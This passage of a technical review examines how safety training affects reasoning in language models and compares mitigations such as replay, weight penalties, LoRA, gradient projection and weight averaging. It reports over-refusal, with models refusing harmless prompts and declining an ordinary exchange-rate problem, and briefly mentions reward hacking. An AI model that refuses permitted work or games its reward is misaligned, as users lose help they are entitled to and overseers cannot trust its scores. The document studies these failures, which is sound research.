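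The added data did not suit most of the skills tested. They came from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat prompts with several answers to each, of which Sun and colleagues used the highest-rated. These answers contained no long reasoning and were not from the models' own earlier training, so the models in effect received SFT on a second unfamiliar dataset alongside the first. Qwen also got worse at following instructions, even though chat answers should have been reasonable practice for that, so topic alone does not explain the result.

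Safety may have declined because most of the training text was chat. Adding an equal number of chat examples increased the text from 4.0 million to 25.2 million tokens, about 84% of which were chat. Training time rose from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes.

Sun and colleagues also tried replay with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO on safety data alone lowered Llama's instruction-following score from 67.3 to 41.2 and raised its StrongREJECT score to 97.7. With replay, the scores were 64.5 and 57.3, both close to their starting values, so replay preserved instruction following mostly by preventing the model from learning the safety behaviour.

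These experiments provide little evidence about replaying reasoning data, because the replayed text contained no long solutions and Sun and colleagues did not test the models trained with replay on competition mathematics.

### Reasoning data in the safety mixture

In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained two models to begin the chain of thought for a harmful request with "Let's think about safety first", and did not train them on the rest of the chain. For replay, they used correct mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Both models were distilled from R1, so these solutions were close to the models' original training data.

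The 8B model received equal numbers of safety and mathematics examples, while the 7B model received only safety examples.

| Model | Replay | Harmful answers | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | – | 49.2 | 94.8 | 54.6 | 46.7 |
| 7B, after | None | 10.4 | 94.4 | 51.0 | 46.7 |
| 8B, before | – | 37.3 | 90.4 | 44.4 | 53.3 |
| 8B, after | Half | 0.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 |

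After 100 steps of safety training with replay, the 7B model solved 32 fewer problems on MATH-500, a drop of 6.4 points. The 8B model, trained for 20 steps without replay, solved two fewer, so a light safety stage can leave mathematical ability almost intact without replay. The comparison does not show that replay did harm, because the models and the number of training steps also differed.

Jeung and colleagues also tested the effect of proportion most directly, by varying the share of replay in the 8B model's training. Most of the gain in safety came when safety data made up 10% of the mixture, or just eight examples, which lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, by about one point. Both measures stayed stable as the safety share rose to 100%, with no replay. With an even mixture, harmful answers on another safety test fell from 36.2% to 7.7%, and ARC-Challenge accuracy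 went from 40.5% to 40.1%. But ARC-Challenge does not require long reasoning, so a model could lose much of its mathematical ability without its score falling.

Another of their experiments suggests that replay can fail even when the replayed data match the skill. They changed the opening words to "I think it's a harmful request" and trained the 8B model with the same settings. Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 47.6% on MATH-500 and from 53.3% to 30.0% on AIME. With an opening that stated a refusal, accuracy fell to 75.8% and 36.7%. In one example, both models declined to answer a harmless problem about exchange rates without trying to solve it, so at least part of the loss was a failure to use the ability. If the settings again made mathematics half of the training data, replay did not stop refusals from spreading to mathematics problems.

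A comparison of several kinds of safety data suggests that replay is often unnecessary. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained four reasoning models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests and 100 answers to harmless requests, with no mathematics or programming data. When the safe responses included some reasoning, the average score on MATH-500, AIME and LiveCodeBench fell by at most 1.0 point in DeepSeek's distilled 7B model and 0.5 in the 32B model. Losses reached 3.4 points in Qwen3-14B and 5.3 in the distilled 8B model, so replay might still have helped those two.

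Refusals with an empty chain of thought were much more damaging in some models. The 32B model's MATH-500 accuracy dropped from 92.2% to 52.2%, and Qwen3-14B's LiveCodeBench score from 63.9% to 25.9%. The 100 harmless examples, whose answers DeepSeek-R1 had written, did not prevent these drops.

The harmless examples did reduce over-refusal, as Wang and colleagues had found with STAR-1. The 7B model refused at most 12% of harmless XSTest questions when trained with these examples and up to 54.7% without them, though it reasoned about equally well either way. Including the examples also made the model slightly easier to attack, raising the share of successful attacks from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%.

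### Replaying safety data during other training

Researchers have studied in more detail the reverse problem of keeping a model safe while it learns other tasks. *DataRx* (2026) reports how the share of safety data affected three chat models fine-tuned on school mathematics. Adding a few examples from one safety dataset made attacks succeed much less often, but adding more sometimes raised the success rate again. Adding more examples from a second dataset made the models less safe. The quality of the replayed examples seems to matter at least as much as their number.

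Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated two ways of learning from the same replayed examples. In the first, the model learns by SFT to reproduce a supplied response. In the second, it learns to match the original model's logits, the raw scores for every possible next token, at each position in that response. The training loss is

task loss + β × SFT loss on replay + α × squared difference in logits on replay

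They set α and β each to 0 or 1, giving four combinations. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on programming, German summaries and science questions in turn, with 5,000 examples per task. Each task also included the same 500 replay examples, of which 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. The table shows averages, in percent, over three task orders.

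| Replay method | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Supplied responses | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Matching the original model | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Training on supplied responses made Mistral far safer, but also made it refuse five times as many harmless requests. Training to match the original model kept both safety and refusals of harmless requests near their starting levels, so Llama still refused most of the difficult harmless requests. Scores on the three new tasks were similar under every method, so those scores alone would not have revealed the over-refusal.

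The mix of replay examples also mattered. With both methods in use, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado changed the replay set to equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and retrained Mistral in two of the task orders. Over-refusal fell by 11 points in one order and 15 in the other, while harmful answers rose by 6 points and 1 point, respectively. They used 500 replay examples throughout, so the experiment does not show how few would be enough.

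Developers usually want to keep the original model's reasoning behaviour, which favours matching its output probabilities over SFT on stored solutions. Matching also preserves the probabilities of good continuations that the stored solutions do not contain, but only in contexts that occur in those solutions. A refusal is much shorter than a mathematical proof, so a method that preserves one may not preserve the other.

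## Limiting how the weights may change

A developer can restrict how safety training changes the model, rather than adding training that supports reasoning, as replay does. The developer can penalise the change, keep it away from certain weights or directions, or undo part of it afterwards. Researchers have tested these restrictions mostly on distilled reasoning models and ordinary chat models, so the results are only indirect evidence about reasoning learned through RL.

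### Penalties and frozen weights

A KL penalty limits how far the model's output probabilities can move. If π₀ is the model just before safety training and π is the model during it, the developer minimises

safety loss + β × KL(π, π₀)

RL subtracts the same penalty from the reward. SAVeR² used a β of 0.001 for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

The penalty mainly protects behaviour on the prompts that the developer uses to compute it. If those prompts are all harmful requests, the penalty compares the two models where the developer wants them to differ, and limits drift on mathematics problems only indirectly. Springer and colleagues show that the loss of a skill depends on how far the models diverge on prompts that call for that skill, which may be very different from the fine-tuning prompts. Computing the penalty on mathematics problems would therefore protect mathematical ability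 more directly.

SAVeR² trains models on reasoning problems as well as harmful requests. When Sun and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals token by token, divergence was high throughout the responses to harmful requests but low on general prompts.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, penalises changes to the weights themselves, in proportion to each weight's importance for the earlier task:

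safety loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Here θ₀ᵢ is the value of weight i before safety training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance Fᵢ is the squared derivative of log π₀(y | x) with respect to weight i, averaged over problems x from the earlier task and the model's answers y. These importances are the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix F. For a small weight change Δθ, the KL divergence is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, so EWC approximates a KL penalty on the earlier task.

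Suppose two weights have importances of 100 and 1, the safety loss has a gradient of 0.1 on both, and λ is 1. Each weight settles where the penalty balances that gradient, so the first moves by 0.001 and the second by 0.1, and the divergence is about 0.005. With a penalty that ignored importance but allowed the same progress on safety, both weights would move by 0.0505 and the divergence would be about 0.13, or 25 times as much.

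EWC has an advantage for abilities learned through RL because its importance values, unlike the reward gradient, do not vanish when RL has converged. They reflect how strongly each weight affects the model's output, whatever the reward. However, EWC also penalises harmless changes in the output, such as writing "half of 16 is 8" instead of "16 / 2 = 8".

Keeping only the diagonal of F makes EWC practical to compute but ignores interactions between weights. If the output depends only on the sum of two weights, raising both by the same amount does twice the damage that EWC predicts. Raising one and lowering the other by that amount does no damage, but EWC gives it the same penalty.

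A developer can also freeze the important weights completely. Xie and colleagues describe a method called RPSA that uses the diagonal of the Fisher matrix to find the weights most critical for reasoning and freezes them during safety training. Each training step becomes

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η × mᵢ × sᵢ

where sᵢ is the safety gradient for weight i, and mᵢ is 0 for a frozen weight and 1 for any other. This amounts to an infinite penalty on some weights and none on the rest. The unfrozen weights can move freely, and small contributions from millions of them may still add up to a large change in the model's reasoning.

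### LoRA

LoRA leaves every original weight in place and restricts the shape of the change. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (α/r) × BA

Training adjusts only B, which has r columns, and A, which has r rows, where r is the rank. The scaling constant α is fixed. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank-1 LoRA trains 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. At rank 1, A responds to a single pattern in the input, and B adds a single direction to the output in proportion to that response. The matrix's output doesn't change for inputs that lack the pattern.

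Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, argue that refusing requires only a change of this kind. Earlier research found that one direction, or a few, in a model's internal activity can control whether it refuses. Training all the weights changes far more than that. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured the change by its stable rank, the sum of the squared strengths of a matrix's separate directions divided by the largest of those squares. A matrix with ten equally strong directions has a stable rank of 10. When they trained all the weights of DeepSeek's distilled 14B model to refuse, the change in most layers had a stable rank of about 40 to 100.

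They then trained DeepSeek's distilled 7B, 8B and 14B models on DirectRefusal, the dataset with the fixed one-sentence chain of thought. They updated all the weights in one version of each model for five passes, and trained the other version with rank-1 LoRA for ten. The LoRA updates changed only the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and not the attention layers. The reasoning tests were AIME, GPQA and two sets of programming tasks, with eight answers per question and a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

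LoRA made the models about as safe as full training did, and their reasoning scores stayed close to those of the original models. The 7B model's reasoning scores rose. There were small losses, mainly for the 8B model on AIME and for the 14B model on AIME and programming. Xue and Mirzasoleiman present the scores only as plots, which makes these losses hard to measure.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that the fully trained models often refused harmless programming tasks. The standard testing program had hidden these refusals by starting each answer with a sentence that introduced a Python script, which pushed the models into writing code and made reasoning models skip their chain of thought. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence, and they suspect it explains the unusually low programming score Jiang and colleagues reported for the original 7B model. Part of the measured loss after full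 training on DirectRefusal therefore occurs because the models fail to use an ability they still have.

#### How much of the model needs to change

Further tests were run on the 14B model to find the smallest sufficient change. Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME and close to the best on GPQA. Training the attention layers too brought no clear benefit. Each MLP layer contains three weight matrices. Training only the "up-projection", which expands the layer's input, worked as well as training all three, and better on programming. Training 16 middle layers out of 48 worked nearly as well as training all of them, but training 16 early or late layers gave worse results.

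The comparison of ranks is weakened because rank 1 may have done well partly from having a larger multiplier on its updates. The training details give a single value of 16 for α, so the multiplier α/r is 16 at rank 1 but only 4 at rank 4.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also used the same learning rate for full training and LoRA, 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is high for full training and moderate for LoRA. Huang and colleagues found severe losses at this rate. Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared shorter and longer runs by testing the models after every pass through the data, but they did not try full training at a lower learning rate. Their experiment shows that LoRA avoids most of the damage done by full training at a high learning rate, but not that it is better than full training at a lower one.

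In a further experiment, the researchers removed the parts of the LoRA update that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of each original weight matrix. This tests a similar idea to Zhu and colleagues' finding that RL avoids the principal weights and SFT does not. The removal made the model less safe, but enlarging the remaining update compensated for this. The balance of safety and reasoning then improved on AIME and GPQA, improved slightly on one programming test and worsened slightly on the other. Avoiding a model's strongest directions therefore seems to help only a little when the update is already small.

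#### Why a narrow task might spare a broad ability

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result with a much simpler model, which multiplies its input by a matrix W. At first, W is the perfect solution to an old task. The model then trains on a new task that relies on different directions of the input. The new task's inputs also contain weak noise in all the other directions, so its loss has two parts:

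s² × (error in the new task's directions)² + σ² × (size of W in all other directions)²

Here, s is the signal strength and σ is the noise strength. The old solution lies in the other directions, where it turns noise into errors. Full training reduces those errors by erasing the old solution. After training converges, the loss on the old task is at least C, the loss of a model that always outputs zero.

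A LoRA update of rank r can change only r directions. If the new task needs k of them, training uses those k for the new task, because they reduce the loss most. It uses any spare ones to erase the strongest directions of the old solution. The result, apart from a term that vanishes as the noise weakens, is

loss on the old task ≤ C × (r − k) / D

where D is the stable rank of the old solution. Suppose the new task needs one direction and the rank is 4, which leaves three spare. If the old ability is spread evenly over 100 directions, its loss is at most 3% of C. If it occupies only three directions, LoRA can erase it completely.

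The new task must also be narrow. If its solution has a stable rank of 10, a rank-1 LoRA update can remove at most 10% of the new task's loss. LoRA should therefore work best for teaching something simple to a model with a complex ability. In simulations with a narrow new task, no LoRA rank preserved an old task with a stable rank of 1.2. Only a few LoRA ranks worked when the old task's stable rank was 15.5, and a wide range worked when it was 118.5.

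Nobody has measured these quantities for refusal and reasoning in a real language model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman infer from earlier research on refusal directions that refusal is narrow, and from the complexity of reasoning that it is broad.

The result for full training also depends on convergence. In the same equations, the model learns the new solution at a speed proportional to s² and loses the old one at a speed proportional to σ². If the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, full training that stops when the model has learned 99% of the new solution erases less than 5% of the old one. By this account, stopping early could protect reasoning as well as LoRA does.

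#### LoRA on chat models

The theory predicts that LoRA helps less when the ability at risk is simple. Xue and Mirzasoleiman consider instruction following simpler than long reasoning, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model to refuse harmful requests and tested it on short language tasks. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and task performance. That fits the prediction, but this model was also far smaller than the reasoning models, which could also explain the result.

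Sun and colleagues ran a larger test in their study of OGPSA, a projection method. They tried LoRA and replay on the chat models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They taught each model to refuse by SFT, by DPO, or by SFT followed by DPO. The table shows instruction-following scores in percent.

| Safety training | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
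| None | 67.3 | 67.3 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| SFT | 57.1 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 51.4 |
| DPO | 41.2 | 59.0 | 63.2 | 61.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 43.3 | 16.8 | 51.9 | 29.4 |

LoRA helped Llama under DPO, but it increased the loss in both models under SFT. The worst result came from SFT followed by DPO, where Llama's score with LoRA fell from 67.28% to 16.82%. Its GPQA score fell from 22.9% to 10.3%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must often have refused to answer or answered in a form the scoring program did not accept.

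These results agree with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's prediction but do not confirm their explanation, because the learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for full training. Developers commonly use a higher learning rate for LoRA because it trains so few parameters. But a low rank restricts only the directions in which each matrix can change, not how far it moves in them, so the hundredfold difference in learning rate could have caused the additional damage whatever the dimension of the ability.

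When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B with QLoRA on the original DirectRefusal data, the model kept its reasoning but was no safer even after 15 passes, so it had apparently learned almost nothing. Keeping reasoning intact counts in a method's favour only if the model also learns to refuse.

LoRA also failed to prevent the 30-point loss in mathematics that Sabbaghi and colleagues found after training their RL-trained model on programming. Programming is probably not a narrow task, so the theory would not predict much protection there.

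### Gradient projection

Gradient projection changes the direction of each training step so that the step does not, to first order, raise the loss on an earlier ability. OGPSA and SAVeR², developed by separate teams whose first authors are both named Sun, apply this method to safety training.

OGPSA removes from the safety gradient s everything that lies along the reference gradients, which represent the abilities to preserve:

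s′ = s − U(Uᵀs)

The columns of U are directions of length 1, at right angles to one another, that together cover the reference gradients. SAVeR² uses a single reasoning gradient g and changes s only when the two conflict:

s′ = s − min(0, ⟨s, g⟩) / ‖g‖² × g

In the earlier example with two weights, g is (2, 1), s is (−1, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. The inner product of g and s is −1, so both methods change the safety gradient from s to (−0.6, 1.2). A step then leaves the reasoning loss unchanged and lowers the safety loss by 0.18, compared with 0.2 without projection and 0.15 with replay.

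The methods differ when the gradients agree. If s is (1, 1), an ordinary step improves both safety and reasoning, and SAVeR² leaves the step unchanged. OGPSA still removes the shared part, which leaves (−0.2, 0.4). The step then lowers the safety loss by 0.02 instead of 0.2 and no longer improves reasoning. OGPSA therefore gives up some useful progress to keep the reference losses from changing.

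#### OGPSA

In OGPSA, Sun and colleagues represented general ability with two reference gradients, one from 200 general chat answers and the other from 200 factually correct answers. They recalculated both every 30 steps during SFT and every 5 steps during DPO. SFT with OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, about an hour longer than plain SFT and an hour shorter than replay.

SFT lowered Qwen's instruction-following score by 1.3 points with OGPSA and 7.0 points without it. Llama's score fell by 7.0 points with OGPSA and 10.2 without. With OGPSA, both models were slightly less resistant to jailbreaks than after plain SFT, by about 3 points on StrongREJECT.

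The table shows what happened when the researchers varied the reference gradients for Qwen. SimpleQA is the test of short factual questions.

| Qwen under SFT | SimpleQA | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3.3 | 64.3 |
| No projection | 0.8 | 57.3 |
| Chat gradient only | 1.2 | 58.0 |
| Factual gradient only | 3.7 | 62.9 |
| Both gradients | 3.6 | 63.0 |
| Both, never recalculated | 1.0 | 58.0 |

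Almost all of the benefit came from the factual gradient, even for instruction following, which chat answers would seem to represent better. A developer therefore has to test whether reference examples protect the intended skill instead of choosing them by subject alone. The benefit also disappeared when the gradients stayed fixed throughout training, which supports Springer and colleagues' warning that conflict can develop during a run that began without it. The number of reference examples mattered much less, and 50 of each kind worked nearly as well as 200.

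The evidence on mathematics is weak. After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B scored 8.8% on AIME 2024 without projection and 9.2% with it. Replacing the other two reference gradients with one from 200 school mathematics problems raised the score to 11.0%. These differences amount to less than one problem out of 30. Sun and colleagues give no AIME scores from before safety training, so we don't know how much ability the training removed. Qwen2.5-7B is also a chat model and does not produce the long chains of thought that safety training might damage.

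#### SAVeR²

SAVeR² was designed for reasoning models and combines projection with several other measures. During its RL stage, GPT-4o scores responses to harmful requests on four points: whether the model recognises the risk in its chain of thought, avoids harmful content throughout the response, gives an answer that agrees with its reasoning, and offers safe help in that answer.

SAVeR²'s choice of reasoning problems for the RL stage may weaken the protection from projection. The method discards problems that the model already solves almost every time, because they provide little reward signal. Safety training could damage the model's performance on these problems without affecting g. To preserve more of the current safety gradient, the method computes g only on the remaining problems that conflict least with it. This leaves out the problems on which the safety step would do the most harm.

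The results for DeepSeek's distilled 7B model do not quite support Sun and colleagues' claim that SAVeR² effectively eliminates the safety tax. The average over five tests fell from 65.50% to 64.82%, a safety tax of 0.68 points. The MMLU score rose, while the average of the other four tests fell by 1.3 points. Programming accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.76% to 33.73%, below the 34.94% that the same model reached after ordinary GRPO with a single safety reward.

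The LiveCodeBench result is not conclusive either. The drop of 6 points has a standard error of about 5 points if the two scores are independent, so it could be chance. The 7B model scored lower on this test after each of the seven kinds of safety training in the comparison, with scores between 29.5% and 36.1%. Either all seven harmed its programming ability, or the original model scored high by chance.

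The average rose by 1.5 points in the 1.5B model and 0.5 in the 14B model. The 7B model's safety average rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, the largest gain of any method in the comparison. A loss of less than one point is a good result for so large a change, and it would be fair to say that the method "greatly reduces the tax".

Over-refusal is a more serious caveat. Sun and colleagues trained two versions of the 7B model, with and without harmless requests in the SAVeR² data. The version trained without them refused 47.7% of harmless test prompts on average, compared with 4.7% for the original model. Including harmless requests reduced the refusal rate to 22.3% but also lowered the average safety score from 99.0% to 96.1%. The safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version trained without harmless requests, so the small reasoning tax was measured on the version that over-refused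 more.

The next table compares versions of the 7B model from which the researchers removed one component at a time.

| Version of SAVeR² | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.1 | 33.7 |
| No projection | 90.6 | 32.5 |
| No reasoning problems | 90.6 | 30.1 |
| No reward for recognising risk | 92.2 | 34.9 |
| No reward for avoiding harmful content | 90.6 | 34.3 |
| No reward for consistency | 91.8 | 30.1 |

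Removing projection lowered the MATH-500 score by 2.5 points and the LiveCodeBench score by 1.2 points (two problems). But removing one of the safety rewards lowered MATH-500 by just as much, and removing another lowered LiveCodeBench by 3.6 points. Neither reward is meant to protect reasoning, so these drops suggest how much the scores vary for other reasons. Projection may help, but its apparent effect in this experiment could be noise. The reasoning problems may protect the model's reasoning at least as much as projection does.

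#### Preserving the output of each layer

Projection against a gradient protects an ability only for small steps. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces a method called NSPO that aims for a stronger guarantee during RL. It runs a general dataset through the original model and collects the inputs to a weight matrix W as the columns of a matrix K. It then restricts each change ΔW so that

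ΔW × K = 0

Since (W + ΔW)K = WK, the changed matrix gives the same output as the original for every input in K, however large the change. If every changed matrix meets this condition, the model's output on the sampled text stays the same. The paper presents this as a better alternative to the KL penalty. The method also doesn't need a reasoning gradient, which stops being informative once RL has converged.

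The difficulty is finding enough directions that the general data do not use. If the inputs have three dimensions and all the columns of K lie in one plane, ΔW can still respond to the direction perpendicular to that plane, but if the columns span all three dimensions, only ΔW = 0 satisfies the condition. A few long solutions contain more tokens than a typical layer has dimensions, so they might leave no direction completely free. The method would then have to treat rarely used directions as free, and the guarantee would hold only approximately.

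### Averaging old and new weights

A developer can also leave safety training unrestricted and reverse part of it afterwards. If θ_old and θ_new are the weights before and after safety training, the averaged model has the weights

(1 − a) × θ_old + a × θ_new

where a is between 0 and 1. This requires no further training, so a developer can quickly test several values of a.

The method predates the work on reasoning models. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), by Lin and colleagues, compared many ways of reducing the loss of language abilities after RL on human preferences, and found averaging particularly effective. The best balance varied between layers, which the researchers attribute to the old and new tasks sharing more features in some layers than in others. They therefore proposed choosing a separate value of a for each layer to maximise the reward while holding the loss of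 older abilities constant.

Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights can reduce the damage to reasoning more than it reduces the gain in safety. If the original model was close to a minimum of the reasoning loss, the damage grows with the square of the weight change, so keeping half of the change causes about a quarter of the damage. The gain in safety may shrink by only about half.

The results for chat models in the OGPSA study roughly fit this pattern. The table shows scores after SFT followed by DPO.

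| Method | Llama: instruction following | Llama: StrongREJECT | Qwen: instruction following | Qwen: StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 67.3 | 56.6 | 64.3 | 44.8 |
| Training all weights | 43.3 | 99.9 | 51.9 | 95.5 |
| Averaging afterwards | 62.1 | 83.3 | 60.4 | 73.4 |
| OGPSA | 57.7 | 94.5 | 64.0 | 97.1 |

In Llama, averaging kept 62% of the safety gain with 22% of the loss in instruction following. In Qwen, it kept 56% of the gain with 31% of the loss. OGPSA was better on both measures in Qwen. In Llama, it made the model safer than averaging did but preserved less instruction following, so neither method was clearly better. A higher value of a would have moved the averaged model closer to OGPSA's level of safety and made the comparison fairer.

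For a model trained by RL, averaging the weights from before and after safety training should be less risky than merging two separately trained models, as Wu and colleagues did. Both sets of weights come from the same RL run, so averaging reduces only the changes that safety training made. A developer who tried this on a model such as DeepSeek-R1 would still have to check that the averaged model resists jailbreaks well enough, since both chat models lost much of their resistance.

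## What model developers report

Most of the experiments described so far add one short round of safety training to a finished model. Companies that build large reasoning models instead report training them in several long stages, with safety as one aim among many. Their technical reports cover training at full scale, which university groups cannot afford, but few give scores from just before and just after a stage.

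### Qwen3-32B

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has the clearest stage-by-stage scores for an RL-trained reasoning model. Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen3-32B in four stages. They started with SFT on long solutions, followed by RL on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. A second round of SFT then taught the model to answer without a chain of thought when asked to. The final stage was RL on more than 20 kinds of general task, such as following instructions and using software tools.

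In the third stage, the team fine-tuned the weights that RL had just trained, so this is a direct case of SFT after reasoning RL. The team tried to protect the model's reasoning by replay, which meant including filtered solutions from the RL-trained model in the SFT data. The table gives scores in thinking mode. Arena-Hard uses another model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

| Test | After reasoning RL | After SFT | After general RL |
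|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

Over the last two stages, the model lost 2.4 points on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench, while its score on GPQA hardly changed. The team averaged the scores of 64 answers to each AIME problem, so chance variation between answers gives the difference a standard error of at most 1.2 points. The AIME drop is about twice that and is probably real, at least for these 30 problems.

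The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability on hard problems. The team accepted this loss in exchange for a more versatile model. The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it. One test would be to continue training a second copy of the model on reasoning alone.

The report does not describe either stage as safety training, so this is not a safety tax. The data for the third stage covered programming, mathematics, translation, role-playing and similar tasks, and the fourth stage rewarded helpfulness and style. The scores are still a rough guide. A full-scale round of SFT on RL-trained weights, with the model's own reasoning mixed in, lowered scores on the two hardest tests by between one and two points. By comparison, Sabbaghi and colleagues' RL-trained model lost 30.7 points in mathematics after SFT on programming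 without replay.

The Qwen team's largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, may have kept all the math ability it gained through reinforcement learning. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1% during 170 steps of reasoning RL, and the finished model scored 85.7%. The team may have measured the 85.1% and 85.7% scores under different settings, so a small loss is still possible.

Many safety experiments use the smaller Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. According to the report, these models learned to reason from larger Qwen3 models, first by SFT on text from the larger models and then by on-policy distillation. Qwen3-32B is therefore the better example of an RL-trained model.

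### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-AI avoided fine-tuning its RL-trained weights. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers ran reasoning RL until it converged, then had that model write solutions. They kept about 600,000 correct ones, added 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the original base model on the mixture. This fine-tuning could not overwrite the weight changes from RL, because the base model had never had them. The base model first learned to reason by imitating the RL-trained model's solutions, and a second round of RL then improved it.

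That second round added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Scores in mathematics and programming rose slightly between the checkpoint before that round and the finished model, while scores for instruction following and user preference rose much more. The finished model solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, which had no safety training.

The safety rewards applied only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, so a rise over the whole stage does not show that they were harmless. If reasoning scores rose by 3 points in the first 1,300 steps and fell by 1 point in the last 400, the stage would still end with a 2-point gain. Comparing scores from step 1,300 with the final scores would reveal such a loss, but the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness were introduced together, so either could have caused it.

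DeepSeek-AI kept training on these rewards brief because longer training risked reward hacking, in which a model learns to get higher scores from the reward model without giving better answers.

The developers also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, because its chains of thought sometimes mixed English and Chinese. In a separate test, this reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept it because it made the text easier to read. Even a reward that seems unrelated to solving problems can therefore reduce reasoning ability somewhat during RL.

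### Merging the stages or choosing their order

Later reports openly discuss forgetting between training stages. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes combining reasoning, tool use and alignment with human preferences in a single RL stage. DeepSeek-AI says this balances the abilities and avoids the catastrophic forgetting often seen when stages follow one another.

Before that stage, the developers used large-scale RL to train a separate specialist for each of several domains, all from the same base model. They then used the specialists to generate training data for the final model. Models trained on this data scored only slightly below the specialists, and the merged RL stage eliminated this difference. As with R1, no single set of weights had to go through reasoning RL and then SFT on something else.

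In *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA chose to train in separate stages. It began with SFT on reasoning text, most of it from versions of DeepSeek-R1. Next came RL on human preferences, which covered helpfulness and harmlessness, and then RL on instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering. Because the preference stage came before RL on mathematics and programming, it could not erode what those later stages taught.

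The preference stage improved reasoning, even though the developers had removed all mathematics and competitive programming problems from its data. The table shows scores for the two models that always reason before answering.

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 59.6 | 70.3 | 66.1 | 75.2 |
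| GPQA | 64.2 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 71.3 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 69.8 | 56.2 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to shorter and less repetitive answers. The reward model gave low scores to chains of thought that never finished, so the models learned to reach an answer within the limit. Both models had been distilled by this stage, which used RL. The result therefore resembles the one in *Beyond SFT*, where safety training by RL left reasoning intact, but only part of the preference data here concerned harmlessness.

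The same stage lowered instruction following by about 21 points in the 8B model and 14 points in the 14B model. RL can evidently cause severe forgetting when its reward conflicts with an earlier skill. Here, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that people like than to answers that obey exact constraints, such as a word limit. In an early run, when the preference data still included mathematics problems, the AIME 2025 score dropped by 2%.

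The developers expect such conflicts when two training stages reward opposite behaviour on similar prompts, for example short answers in one and detailed working in the other. By this reasoning, learning to refuse to help with fraud should rarely interfere with competition mathematics, but interference is more likely in chemistry, biology and computer security, where harmful and harmless questions look alike.

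For NVIDIA's next model, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, moved instruction-following training to the start because it lowered preference scores, while later preference training now had little effect on instruction following. They conclude that the best order depends on the model and its data. A developer therefore cannot assume that a published order will prevent forgetting in a different model.

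The *Nemotron-Cascade 2* pipeline also protects against the safety tax, because the model saw its safety examples before any RL. These made up about 4,000 of the more than 25 million SFT examples. Refusals learned this early cannot damage reasoning that the model learns later, but later reasoning training may weaken the refusals, as Yong and Bach found for other models. The paper's main results include no test of refusals, so they do not show whether this happened.

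### Repairing losses with earlier checkpoints

Ordering the training stages well did not prevent every loss in Nemotron-Cascade 2. As the number of RL tasks grew, scores in different subjects rose and fell from stage to stage, and some stages shortened the model's chain of thought and made it worse at mathematics. Yang and colleagues responded by using on-policy distillation, which Thinking Machines had used to restore instruction following.

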